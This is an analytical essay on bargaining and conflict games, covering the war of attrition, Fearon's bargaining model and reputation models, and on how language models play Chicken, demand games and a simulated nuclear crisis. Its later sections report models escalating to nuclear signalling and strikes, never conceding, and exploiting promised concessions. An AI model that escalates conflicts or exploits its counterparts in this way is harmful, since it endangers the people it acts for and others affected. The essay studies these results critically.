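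Even a LOLA responder resists unfair offers only in some situations. With a look-ahead of 1, Hutter's formulas imply that the responder becomes less accepting of unfair offers if both probabilities start at 50%. But if the proposer already makes unfair offers 95% of the time, the responder has little influence on the proposer's next step and becomes more accepting.

Hutter plotted only the directions in which the agents would learn, but Willi and colleagues trained agents on the same game. With a look-ahead of 0.2, every method led to the unfair split. With a look-ahead of 5, COLA reliably led to the even split, but LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent did not. COLA trains agents to predict each other's learning steps consistently.

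This is better evidence for the value of accurate forecasts than the Chicken experiments, in which several methods with large prediction errors also avoided a crash. But the result may have been fair partly because the options were limited. The proposer could offer the responder no more than an even split, and the responder had to accept 5:5. If the responder could have rejected an even split and held out for 8, it might have used its influence to get the larger share.

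People also seem to reject offers partly to influence proposers. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) tested a version in which the proposer never learned how the responder had reacted to an unequal offer. Responders rejected offers less often than in a control group with informed proposers, but they still rejected many. Abbink and colleagues conclude that people reject offers to teach proposers and to resist unfairness. A LOLA responder has only the teaching motive, so it would have no reason to reject an offer if the proposer couldn't learn from the rejection.

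The agents in the experiments by Hutter and by Willi and colleagues know each other's payoffs, so those experiments don't test the effect of private information. The game Deal or No Deal does test it, because the players' valuations are private. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 study of this game by Mike Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with people less often than one trained to imitate human negotiators.

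An agent whose offers fail more often isn't necessarily a worse negotiator. When company 2's alternative may be worth anything from 0 to 10, a proposer can avoid every failure only by offering the full 10 and keeping nothing. A proposer earns the most by offering 5, even though half of its offers then fail.

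## The war of attrition: conflict as costly waiting

In the ultimatum game, a rejected offer ends the negotiation, but in many real disputes the two sides can try again later and lose only the time in between. The *war of attrition* models this kind of conflict. Both sides incur losses until one quits, and the other takes the prize.

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) uses the war of attrition to explain how animals settle contests without fighting. For example, two birds may want a territory too small for both. They display at each other, losing energy and breeding time, until one gives up. The prize is only the difference in value between this territory and the next-best one, since the loser can still breed elsewhere.

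### How long to hold out

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each agent loses 1 per unit of time it holds out. If agent 1 is prepared to wait until time 8 and agent 2 until time 3, the contest ends at time 3. Agent 1 then gets 10 − 3 = 7 and agent 2 gets −3.

A population in which everyone quits at the same time can't be stable. If everyone quits at time 3, an agent that waits slightly longer always wins. If everyone quits after time 5, each agent has an even chance of winning but a negative average payoff, so it would do better to quit at once. Agents' quitting times therefore have to be unpredictable.

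To find the equilibrium, suppose that agent 2 is still waiting and quits at a rate λ. If agent 1 waits for a short time dt longer, it loses dt and wins 10 with probability λ dt. It is indifferent between waiting and quitting only if 10λ = 1, so λ must be 1/10 however long the contest has already lasted. Quitting times therefore follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance that an agent is willing to wait until time t is e^(−t/10). The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) prove that drawing a quitting time from this distribution is the game's only *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare alternative can displace once a whole population has adopted it.

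The contest ends when either agent quits. Each quits at a rate of 1/10 per unit of time, so the contest lasts 5 units on average. By then each agent has lost an average of 5 by waiting, and their combined loss equals the value of the prize. Each agent wins half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so its average net gain is zero, the same as if it had quit immediately.

When the agents contest the 6:4 and 4:6 contracts, each is sure of at least 4 once they agree, so the prize is only the remaining 2. The same calculation gives a quitting rate of 1/2 and an average contest length of 1 unit of time. The agents waste 2 of the 10, and each ends up with 4 on average.

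### The same dispute under two names

The prize is again 10, but each agent now has only two choices, to quit at once or to hold out until a fixed time t. If both make the same choice, they share the prize.

| | Agent 2 holds out | Agent 2 quits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds out | 5 − t, 5 − t | 10, 0 |
| Agent 1 quits | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If t is below 5, holding out is better whatever the other agent does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If t is above 5, an agent that faces a firm opponent does better by quitting, and the game is Chicken. The prize, the cost of waiting and what the agents want are the same in both cases, which differ only in the cut-off that the modeler chooses.

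The cut-off t also determines how much the agents waste in the symmetric equilibrium. When t is below 5, both always hold out and together waste 2t. When t is above 5, each holds out with probability 5/t, and together they waste 50/t on average.

| Cut-off (t) | T, R, S, P | Game | How often each holds out | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 5, 0, 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | always | 4 |
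| 4 | 10, 5, 0, 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | always | 8 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0, 0 | borderline | always | 10 |
| 10 | 10, 5, 0, −5 | Chicken | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 10, 5, 0, −15 | Chicken | 25% | 2.5 |

The agents waste as much as in the full game only in the borderline case. A longer cut-off makes the clash look worse but reduces the predicted waste, because the agents risk a clash less often.

With only 2 at stake, the boundary between the two games is at time 1. A cut-off of 5 gives payoffs of 6, 5, 4 and 0, the same as the Chicken table in the running example. The agents lose 4% of the 10 in that game's mixed equilibrium and 20% in the full war of attrition. An agent in Chicken has to risk the entire loss from a clash in a single decision, whereas in the war of attrition it can wait a little longer and then decide again. This makes it easier to start a fight and to keep going.

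### Conventions and announcements

Maynard Smith observed that rational players would toss a coin and let the loser retreat immediately. Animals can achieve much the same result by using a visible difference between them, even one that would not affect a long contest. For example, if whoever arrives first is prepared to wait until time 12 and whoever arrives second quits at once, an agent that arrives first half the time gets 5 on average. An agent that ignored the convention and always outlasted the other would get 10 from latecomers but lose 2 against early arrivals, for an average of 4.

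The zoologist Hans Kummer had seen something like this in hamadryas baboons. He left a male and a female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The newcomer avoided conflict. When Kummer later repeated the experiment with another female and swapped the males' roles, the male that arrived first again kept the female.

The opposite convention, in which the latecomer wins, is just as stable, so whichever becomes established first will last. This is a problem for agents that learned separately, because an agent from a population where early arrivals win may meet one from a population where latecomers win. Half the time both would expect to win, and they would wait until time 12 for a prize worth 10.

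Maynard Smith also asked whether a contestant should announce how long it will wait. If others believed such announcements, everyone would promise to wait forever. He argued that even a truthful announcement that can't be withdrawn brings no advantage. If an agent visibly binds itself to wait until time 12, but the rest of the population ignores this and keeps quitting at random, the agent still gets zero on average.

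This differs from Schelling's conclusion because the two arguments apply to different opponents. An agent that ignores the announcement loses about 4 on average, while one that reasons about the current contest would quit at once and lose nothing. Commitment therefore works against an opponent that reasons this way but not against one that follows a fixed habit.

### Waiting as evidence

In the game so far, both agents know what the prize is worth. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) studied contests in which each side has private information, such as how hungry it is. An agent then doesn't have to choose its quitting time at random. It waits longer the more it values the prize, and its opponent can't predict when it will quit because the opponent doesn't know that value.

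Suppose each agent's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Once everyone with a value below x has quit, an opponent with a value between x and x + dx is the next to go, and the chance of facing one is dx/(10 − x). An agent with value x should be just willing to wait for that chance, so the extra waiting time is x dx/(10 − x). Adding up these steps, an agent with value v quits at time

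10 ln(10/(10 − v)) − v.

An agent that values the prize at 2 quits after 0.2 units of time, one that values it at 5 after 1.9, and one that values it at 8 after 8.1. If both agents are still waiting at time 2, each has learned that the other values the prize at more than 5. This evidence is harder to fake than a claim, because an agent with a low value would lose by waiting that long.

The delay now has some use, because the prize always goes to the agent that values it more. On average, the winner values the prize at 6.7 and the two agents together lose 3.3 by waiting, so they waste half the prize's value instead of all of it.

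However, private information doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play. Nalebuff and Riley found a continuum of asymmetric equilibria alongside the symmetric one. If the agents can tell each other apart, even by something that doesn't affect their payoffs, one may behave much more aggressively than the other.

### Bargaining first, enforcing later

Political scientists also disagreed about which game to use. In the 1980s, many explained international cooperation by modeling each issue as its own two-by-two game, most often the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1991 Krasner argued that battle of the sexes was the more common problem. James Morrow extended that game in 1994 to show that disputes over distribution can also stop states from pooling information that would help them all.

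In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon objected to choosing between the two kinds of game, because states usually face both in turn. He called Chicken and battle of the sexes "minimal models" of bargaining, which leave out delay and private information. He thought they were so minimal that his colleagues often failed to recognise them as models of bargaining. Krasner, for instance, had grouped Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

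Fearon modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition over two possible deals. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that follows, a state needs some time to detect cheating, and once it does, both states stop cooperating permanently.

In the running example, suppose the joint project earns 10 a year and both companies discount future income by 10% a year. The better contract is worth an extra 2 a year forever, which is 20 in today's money. An agent that holds out gives up the 4 a year it would get by yielding. For each agent to be indifferent between holding out and yielding, the other must therefore yield at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a year. Agreement then takes 2.5 years on average. It takes 5 years if the discount rate is 5%, and 25 years if it is 1%.

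Caring more about the future therefore lengthens the dispute, because the better contract is worth more in total and a year's delay matters less. The model also includes the opposite effect, emphasised by earlier theorists, that patience helps states cooperate by making them fear retaliation. Suppose a company could earn 12 a year by cheating until the other noticed. At a discount rate of 10%, a company that gets 4 a year from the contract will honour it if detection takes less than about four years, while one that gets only 1 a year will honour it only if detection takes less than about ten months. Halving the discount rate doubles both limits. But once a 9:1 contract is enforceable, it is also worth demanding, so better enforcement can give the parties more to fight over.

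In this equilibrium, each company does only as well as if it had yielded at once and received 4 a year. Together they lose 20% of the project's value at any discount rate, because the patient companies that wait 25 years also care less about waiting. The longer delay may still matter to people outside the negotiation who would have benefited from the project.

The effect persists in another version of Fearon's model, in which each state knows only its own cost of going without a deal. States with lower costs wait longer. His formula for their quitting times implies an average delay of about 3 years at a discount rate of 10% and 6 years at 5%, although the average he states is more than three times as long.

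Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as the reasoning of someone in a war of attrition, who accepts the cost of an arms race because he expects the other side to back down first. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the decisive concessions came just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired.

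Fearon also notes that border disputes, where any settlement should last a long time, often drag on for decades, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets. This pattern fits the model, but he doesn't offer it as a systematic test, because leaders' discount rates are hard to measure. There is also a selection problem, because states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal nobody could enforce. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find few that failed over enforcement.

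The political scientist Duncan Snidal had already suggested in 1985 that a longer horizon could make states care more about distribution, but he expected the stability of an agreement to matter more. Fearon's model shows that the concern about distribution can dominate. Its most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. If the parties can instead propose any division and know each other's payoffs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate.

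When bargainers have private information, theorists disagree about what happens as the losses from waiting shrink. Under the *Coase conjecture*, named after the economist Ronald Coase, the bargainers then agree immediately. This holds if one side makes all the offers, only the other has private information, and both know that a deal is worthwhile. When both sides can make offers, some equilibria have no delay, and in others the delay grows without limit.

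### When either side might be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) gives a reason why a war of attrition can develop even when the parties can propose any split. In the model, each agent is probably flexible but may be stubborn, meaning it always makes the same demand and accepts nothing less. A flexible agent can pretend to be stubborn.

Suppose both agents have demanded 6 and agent 1 now offers to settle for 5.5. A stubborn agent would never make that offer, so agent 1 has revealed that it is flexible. Agent 2 may still be stubborn, and if it is flexible, it can pretend to be stubborn until agent 1 gives in. Abreu and Gul proved that if the agents can make offers frequently, an agent that reveals its flexibility ends up accepting the other's demand almost at once. Offering a compromise is then no better than surrendering, so each agent effectively chooses between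 holding out and yielding. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, contrasts this with earlier models, in which the result depended heavily on who made offers and how often.

With a discount rate of 10% and demands of 6 on both sides, each agent yields at a rate of 20% a year, as in Fearon's model. Unlike an ordinary war of attrition, which has many equilibria, this one has only one. As time passes, an agent that hasn't yielded looks more likely to be stubborn, and both agents must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. Otherwise, one would know that further waiting was useless while the other was still about to yield. If each agent has a 1% chance of being stubborn, that moment comes after 23 years.

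If the two agents start with different reputations, the one less likely to be stubborn must sometimes give way immediately for the timing to work. Suppose agent 1 is stubborn with probability 10% and agent 2 with probability 1%. Agent 2 yields at once 90% of the time. On average, a flexible agent 1 gets 5.8 and a flexible agent 2 gets 4. A company could therefore gain a lot if other companies merely suspected that its agent was stubborn.

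When the reputations are equal and the only stubborn demand on each side is 6, each flexible agent gets only 4 on average and the pair loses at least 20% of the gain, even if stubborn agents are extremely rare. But if agent 2 might be the kind that insists on 5, agent 1, which demands 6, often concedes at once. It does so about 60% of the time if each agent is stubborn with probability 1%, and 94% of the time if that probability is one in a million. As in Zeuthen's procedure, the side that demands more is under more pressure to concede.

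Abreu and Gul proved a general version of this result. If many stubborn demands are possible and all stubborn types become very rare, delay disappears. Each side's share is then inversely proportional to its discount rate, so two equally patient agents get 5 each. A model with only two demands therefore still has a loss that a richer set of demands would remove.

The result depends on stubborn types being rare and completely rigid. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that the details of the bargaining procedure could matter again if, for example, some types demanded a certain share but would accept 80% of it. Two stubborn agents also never agree. If each agent has a 1% chance of being stubborn, this happens in one pair in 10,000, but if half of all agents were stubborn, it would happen in a quarter of pairs. LOQA and the level-2 agent, which kept crashing in repeated Chicken, behaved like two stubborn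 agents.

### What learning agents do

There is far less evidence on learning agents in the war of attrition than in Chicken, but a calculation suggests how naive learners would behave. Suppose the prize is 10 and each agent adjusts only the rate at which it quits. If agent 1 quits at rate a and agent 2 at rate b, agent 1's average payoff is

(10b − 1)/(a + b).

Agent 1 does better by quitting more slowly if b is above 1/10 and faster if b is below 1/10. When agent 2 becomes slightly more patient than the equilibrium requires, agent 1 learns to quit sooner, which gives agent 2 a reason to wait even longer. One agent should therefore end up waiting and the other quitting almost at once, as happens with naive learners in Chicken. They would waste a lot while learning but little afterwards. Maynard Smith's exponential waiting times, like the mixed equilibria of the small games, are more plausible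 among strangers drawn from one large population.

Researchers have studied learning more closely in *all-pay auctions*, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid. In the war of attrition, the winner pays only as much as the loser does. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) studies *no-regret* learners, whose average payoff in the long run is at least as high as the best single fixed strategy would have earned them. In its experiments, this property was generally enough to explain why bidding in all-pay auctions converged.

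*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) reports more trouble when learners can choose only from a restricted set of strategies. Bidders with private values had to use strategies that were linear in their value for the prize. This turned the auction into a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy loses to another and none is a stable choice. Adding the equilibrium strategy to the set didn't always lead the learners to it, and adding one close to it was sometimes not enough. The same restriction did little harm in ordinary auctions, where losers pay nothing. A designer who simplifies an agent's choices could therefore create instability that the full contest doesn't have.

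The closest evidence on the war of attrition itself comes from *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), where agents built on language models tended to end the game early even without additional training. They held out longer in a version where conditions changed over time. Ending early avoids most of the waste. The agents may have found an efficient convention, or they may be easy to exploit because they give up the prize to any opponent that seems willing to wait. To tell which, an experimenter would have to pair them with an opponent that never quits first.

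## Language models in the small games, in bargaining and in a simulated crisis

Language models that quit a war of attrition early might be cautious in every conflict or only in that game. If Chicken and battle of the sexes are good models of conflict over gains, a language model's play in them should help predict how much it demands in bargaining and whether it backs down in a crisis. Four studies from 2026 allow a partial check, because some of the same language models played both the small games and richer ones.

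### How copies of one model score

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 invented dilemmas, such as whether two rival states should limit autonomous weapons. Of these, 379 have the payoff order of Chicken and 141 have that of Battle of the Sexes. Each model reads one side's account of a dilemma and picks one of two moves, then does the same with the other side's account in a separate query. Cobben and colleagues pair the two answers, so each model plays a copy of itself without seeing the copy's move.

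The score is the share of dilemmas in which a pair's moves produce the highest total payoff available. The average score was 0.77 in Chicken and 0.47 in Battle of the Sexes. The table includes the Prisoner's Dilemma for comparison.

| Model | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
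| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the running example, the total is 10 whether one agent yields or both do, so only a crash would count as a failure. Cobben and colleagues found the same tie in 33% of their Chicken dilemmas, and in those a lopsided division counts as much as an even one. In 61%, mutual yielding alone has the highest total, and in the other 6% the total is highest when one side gives way. Counting only mutual yielding as a success leaves the average score at 0.77 but lowers Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 0.54 to 0.40.

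Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium in Chicken, and pairs ended at one of the game's two pure equilibria in only 13% of dilemmas. A high score therefore shows that a model does well with an equally cautious copy of itself, but not how it would do against an opponent that won't yield.

A model's score in one of the two small games doesn't even predict its score in the other very well. Across the 15 models, the correlation between Chicken and Battle of the Sexes scores is about 0.57, so one score accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. The correlation between Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma is almost as high, about 0.49. With so few models, these figures are rough, and the true correlation between the two small games could be anything from weak to strong.

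### Why copies do badly in battle of the sexes

Copies of one model have particular trouble agreeing in battle of the sexes. Suppose a model names the contract that favours its own side with probability q, whichever side it is on. Two copies agree only if exactly one of them names the contract that favours its own side, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), at most one half. The average score of 0.47 is close to that maximum, and also to the 48% agreement rate at the mixed equilibrium of the running example. But scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.68, so the models didn't all behave as if they were tossing coins.

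GPT-5 Nano's score of 0.23 fits a model that insists 87% of the time and one that insists 13% of the time equally well, because two agents that usually insist fail as often in this game as two that yield at the same rate. Cobben and colleagues attribute the failures to insistence. When they paired different models, the average score in battle of the sexes rose by 6 points, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano each gained more than 20, because an insistent model sometimes met a yielding one.

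Stastny and colleagues found the opposite with their learning agents, which did worse with partners from other training runs. Those agents had trained together and settled into matching roles, while two copies of a language model have the same habits. Self-play therefore makes coordination look easier for the learning agents and harder for language models.

Claude 4.5 Opus scored above one half, so it must have used something in the stories that pointed both sides to the same option. Cobben and colleagues removed such clues by showing 14 of the models only the payoffs, with the moves labelled A and B. Claude 4.5 Opus's score in Battle of the Sexes fell from 0.68 to 0.11, and the average score fell by 23 points. In Chicken, the average rose by 2 points, so most models don't need a story about disaster to avoid a crash.

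By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored 0.94 in battle of the sexes, but it scored 0 in a control game where one move is best for both sides. It apparently picked the same label every time, which guarantees a match in battle of the sexes without showing how the model handles conflict.

### One risk, three games

Cobben and colleagues built their dilemmas from a database of 1,612 AI risks. They used GPT-5.1 to classify which risks involve strategic interaction and which of six standard games could represent each one. It selected 604 risks and matched each to about three games on average. It labelled 501 as a possible Prisoner's Dilemma, 386 as possible Chicken and 149 as a possible Battle of the Sexes.

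The average of three is partly due to the instructions, which told the model to "be generous about game fit". But the overlap is also easy to produce by hand. In one dilemma, two defence ministers choose whether to limit or accelerate autonomous weapons. The worst outcome for either is to be the only one who accepts limits, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both accelerating were even worse, it would be Chicken. The average score is 0.47 in one game and 0.77 in the other, so a judgement about which outcome is worst could change how safe the models look.

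All six games are symmetric. Cobben and colleagues argue that unequal roles would mix the strategic problem with differences in power or information. Only 12 of the 144 distinct two-by-two games are symmetric, and they use the six best known. Limiting the set to symmetric games makes the results easy to compare, but it leaves out the kind of dispute that Stastny and colleagues studied, in which each side can appeal to a different rule of fairness.

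Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their dilemmas also leave out repeated play, sequences of moves and private information, but they argue that a failure is informative because the setting is so simple. That is reasonable, since a model that crashes into its own copy in a clearly described dilemma is unlikely to do better when it also has to guess what the other side wants. But the same simplicity means that a success in Chicken gives much less assurance about more complex conflicts.

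### From Chicken to the demand game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the same models behave consistently in small games and in bargaining. In the study, 25 models played 38 games, including two versions of Chicken, two of battle of the sexes and a Nash demand game over 100 tokens. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players saw the full history.

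The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the demand game, however, average demands stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 of the total, or 3.2 to 5.1 in the running example. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressive bargaining are separate traits. If so, we can't use a game that measures willingness to cooperate to predict which models will demand more.

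His evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The range of 0.32 to 0.51 comes from games between models, and only the 16 cheaper models played each other. The most cooperative of these was Gemini 3 Flash, at 57%. The four models that cooperate about 70% of the time played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition. Affonso gives no figure for the correlation between cooperation and demands. But he reports that Anthropic's models, which include the four most cooperative, demanded 32–41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some connection between the two.

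The range is also less narrow than it seems, because small differences near the limit matter a lot in a demand game. Two agents that always ask for 51 tokens get nothing, while two that always ask for 32 leave 36 tokens unclaimed. The average demand also doesn't show how often agents fail. An agent that always asks for 50 has the same average demand as one that asks for 30 half the time and 70 half the time. Two of the first kind never fail, but two of the second kind fail in the quarter of rounds when both ask for 70.

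The cooperation rates come from ten games that don't include Chicken, which Affonso counts as a game of risk. He doesn't list each model's results in Chicken, but his index of risk-taking is the share of rounds in the Chicken games in which a model chose the risky move. The index was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Fifteen models had cooperation rates below 40%, so at least ten of these rarely stood firm in Chicken. Many models that will exploit a partner in other games are therefore cautious when both players could crash, as DeepSeek V3.2 is in the table above.

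Most models play Chicken almost identically, but in the demand game the highest average demand is more than one and a half times the lowest. Their play in Chicken can't explain such a difference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to predict bargaining. In the running example, an agent that stands firm 9% of the time is also easy to exploit. Two such agents get 4.96 each, but an opponent that always stands firm against one of them gets 5.46.

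Affonso also checked how much of the models' behaviour across games a few general traits could explain. The two most important traits explained about 35% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, especially for the frontier models, which played each condition only once. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that one or two games can substitute for the others. Affonso has published the full data, so other researchers could calculate the missing correlation between firmness in Chicken and demands.

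### Crashes without stubbornness

When Chicken is repeated, a crash can be a misleading sign that an agent refuses to give way, even though it looks like a refusal in a one-shot game. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) show this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in four games, including two-player Snowdrift, which has the same payoff order as Chicken. An agent got 5 for standing firm against a yielder, 3 if both yielded, 1 for yielding to a firm opponent and 0 in a crash. The prompt gave these payoffs but not the name of the game, and the agents weren't told that it would last ten rounds.

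When the agents couldn't send messages, two of the models changed their move almost every round. Both agents switched moves every round in 583 of 600 pairs built on Qwen 2.5 7B and in 526 of 599 pairs built on Granite 3.3 8B. In 88% of those Qwen pairs and 80% of those Granite pairs, the agents switched in step, so they both yielded in one round and crashed in the next.

| Pattern | First round | Second round | Third round | Average per round |
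|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating in step | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Taking turns | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Always yielding | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The agents in the first two rows all change moves every round and differ only in whether they happened to start with the same move. Agents that start differently share the gain equally over time, as they would under a well-designed convention. Agents that start alike lose half of the gain and do slightly worse than at the mixed equilibrium, where each would average 1.67.

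The crashes in half of all Snowdrift rounds probably come from a habit of switching moves rather than from any attempt to get the larger share. Lorè and colleagues found the same alternation in Harmony, where one move is better for each agent whatever the other does and there is nothing to fight over. Both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs in that game. An observer who saw only the Snowdrift crash rate could mistake the crashes for a fierce dispute over who should yield, as with the learning agents that crashed because they made bad forecasts.

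The effect depends heavily on the model, since the other two, Falcon and Gemma, switched much less often over the four games. All four models are far smaller than those in the other studies, so their behavior may be weak evidence of how frontier systems behave.

### A crisis with signals, accidents and deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a much richer conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

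On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action. The action didn't have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that goes up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers or a ranking.

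The simulation also had a small probability of accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told that the change was unintended. Disaster could therefore result from a risk that neither side fully controlled. The experiments with learning agents in Chicken did not include this kind of risk. Payne's game also has most of the other features that the small games lack, including a wide range of moves, uncertainty about the other side's resolve, and unequal positions.

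Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 45 choices, or about 7% of the total. Payne also found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When each side found the other highly credible, the conflict sped up instead of settling down.

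Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to learn, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. He doesn't establish which explanation is right. The models never gave the other side anything, but they did sometimes become less aggressive. "Never conceded" is therefore a narrower finding than "never swerved", since a player of Chicken who returned to the starting position would count as having swerved.

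Deadlines made a large difference. Nine games had no stated deadline and 12 had one. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, but won six of the eight with one. The median of its peak escalation level in each game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (above a threat of strategic nuclear strikes). Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. An approaching deadline led to attacks in these games, not to concessions as in the trade talks that Fearon described.

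### What the 95% counts

Payne's overview of the tournament reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations without any use of weapons, so this widely quoted figure is not the share of games in which someone used a weapon. The table converts his percentages for each model into counts. Each model has 14 entries because a game against a copy of itself counts twice.

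| Model | Nuclear signalling | Crossed the threshold for tactical use | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Nuclear signalling appears in 41 of the 42 entries, so only one side signalled in one game. Both sides signalled in the other 20 of the 21 games, which gives the 95% figure.

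Thirty-two entries are above the threshold for tactical nuclear use, so at least one side crossed it in at least 16 of the 21 games. But the scale places a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use, so a model that went straight to such a threat would cross the threshold without using a nuclear weapon. The number of entries may therefore overstate actual use.

Strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, by turn 4 of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident in the simulation raised its choice to the maximum. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

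### Two models in both settings

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played both Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas and Payne's crisis, so their results can be compared directly.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies yield in Chicken | 97% | 95% |
| Both copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 18% |
| Crossed the tactical threshold in the crisis | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Chose a concession in the crisis | never | never |

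GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not reliably back down when a crisis became dangerous, although their results in Chicken suggested that they would. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. The best evidence that Chicken predicts behavior in a crisis is GPT-5.2's play without a deadline, when it was so restrained that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it. It lost most of that restraint when it faced defeat at a deadline.

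The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a reliable guide either. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated with a copy of itself in only 18% of Cobben and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas, but it was among the most cooperative models in Affonso's repeated games. Much of the difference may come from repetition, since a model can punish a partner for defecting only if there is another round.

Different payoffs could explain part of the gap between Chicken and the crisis. In the running example, where yielding brings 4, the critical risk (the highest chance of a crash worth accepting) is one third. If yielding brought only 1, the critical risk would rise to five sixths. If it brought nothing, any risk short of certainty would be worth accepting. A leader who faces final defeat on the next turn is close to that last case and has little reason left to swerve.

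Chicken also assumes that the crash is the worst outcome for both sides, but every game in Payne's simulation produced a winner. In one game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 launched its final attack, an accident escalated the attack into strategic nuclear war, and Payne describes Gemini 3 Flash as annihilated. A model that expects to be declared the winner after a nuclear strike doesn't face the same choice as a driver in Chicken.

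The models may have been as cautious in the crisis as they were in Chicken, but in a game where yielding was worse and attacking was better. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that they abandoned their caution. Either way, the Chicken score didn't predict how they would act, because Chicken fixes in advance how much a player keeps by yielding, and the crisis depended on that amount.

### Whether announcements bind

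Unlike Schelling's house buyer, a language model that announces a move usually gives up nothing, so its partner has to judge whether the model will do what it said. In the running example, the partner does better by yielding to a threat to stand firm if the threat is more than 20% reliable, but it gains from standing firm after a promise to yield only if the promise is more than 80% reliable.

Cobben and colleagues tested how six models respond to promises to yield. They added a sentence to each side's dilemma stating that the other side had promised to choose the collectively better move, which in Chicken is usually to swerve. Some versions described the promise as a message and others as a binding contract. Mutual crashes in Chicken rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

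The models' reaction makes sense if they believed what they read, since standing firm is the best reply to an opponent who is certain to yield. But both copies received the same assurance about each other, so both could try to exploit it. The experiment didn't hold either copy to the promise described in the other's prompt. A real contract would have prevented those crashes, so the 38% measures how often both sides exploited a promised concession, not how often binding contracts fail.

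In the same experiments, a mediator who recommended a move to each side worked better, raising the average score over all six games by 31 points. The mediator recommended the moves that lead to the best collective outcome, so the models only had to follow the advice. In a real dispute over 6:4 and 4:6, the two sides would first have to agree on a mediator, or on how the mediator should choose.

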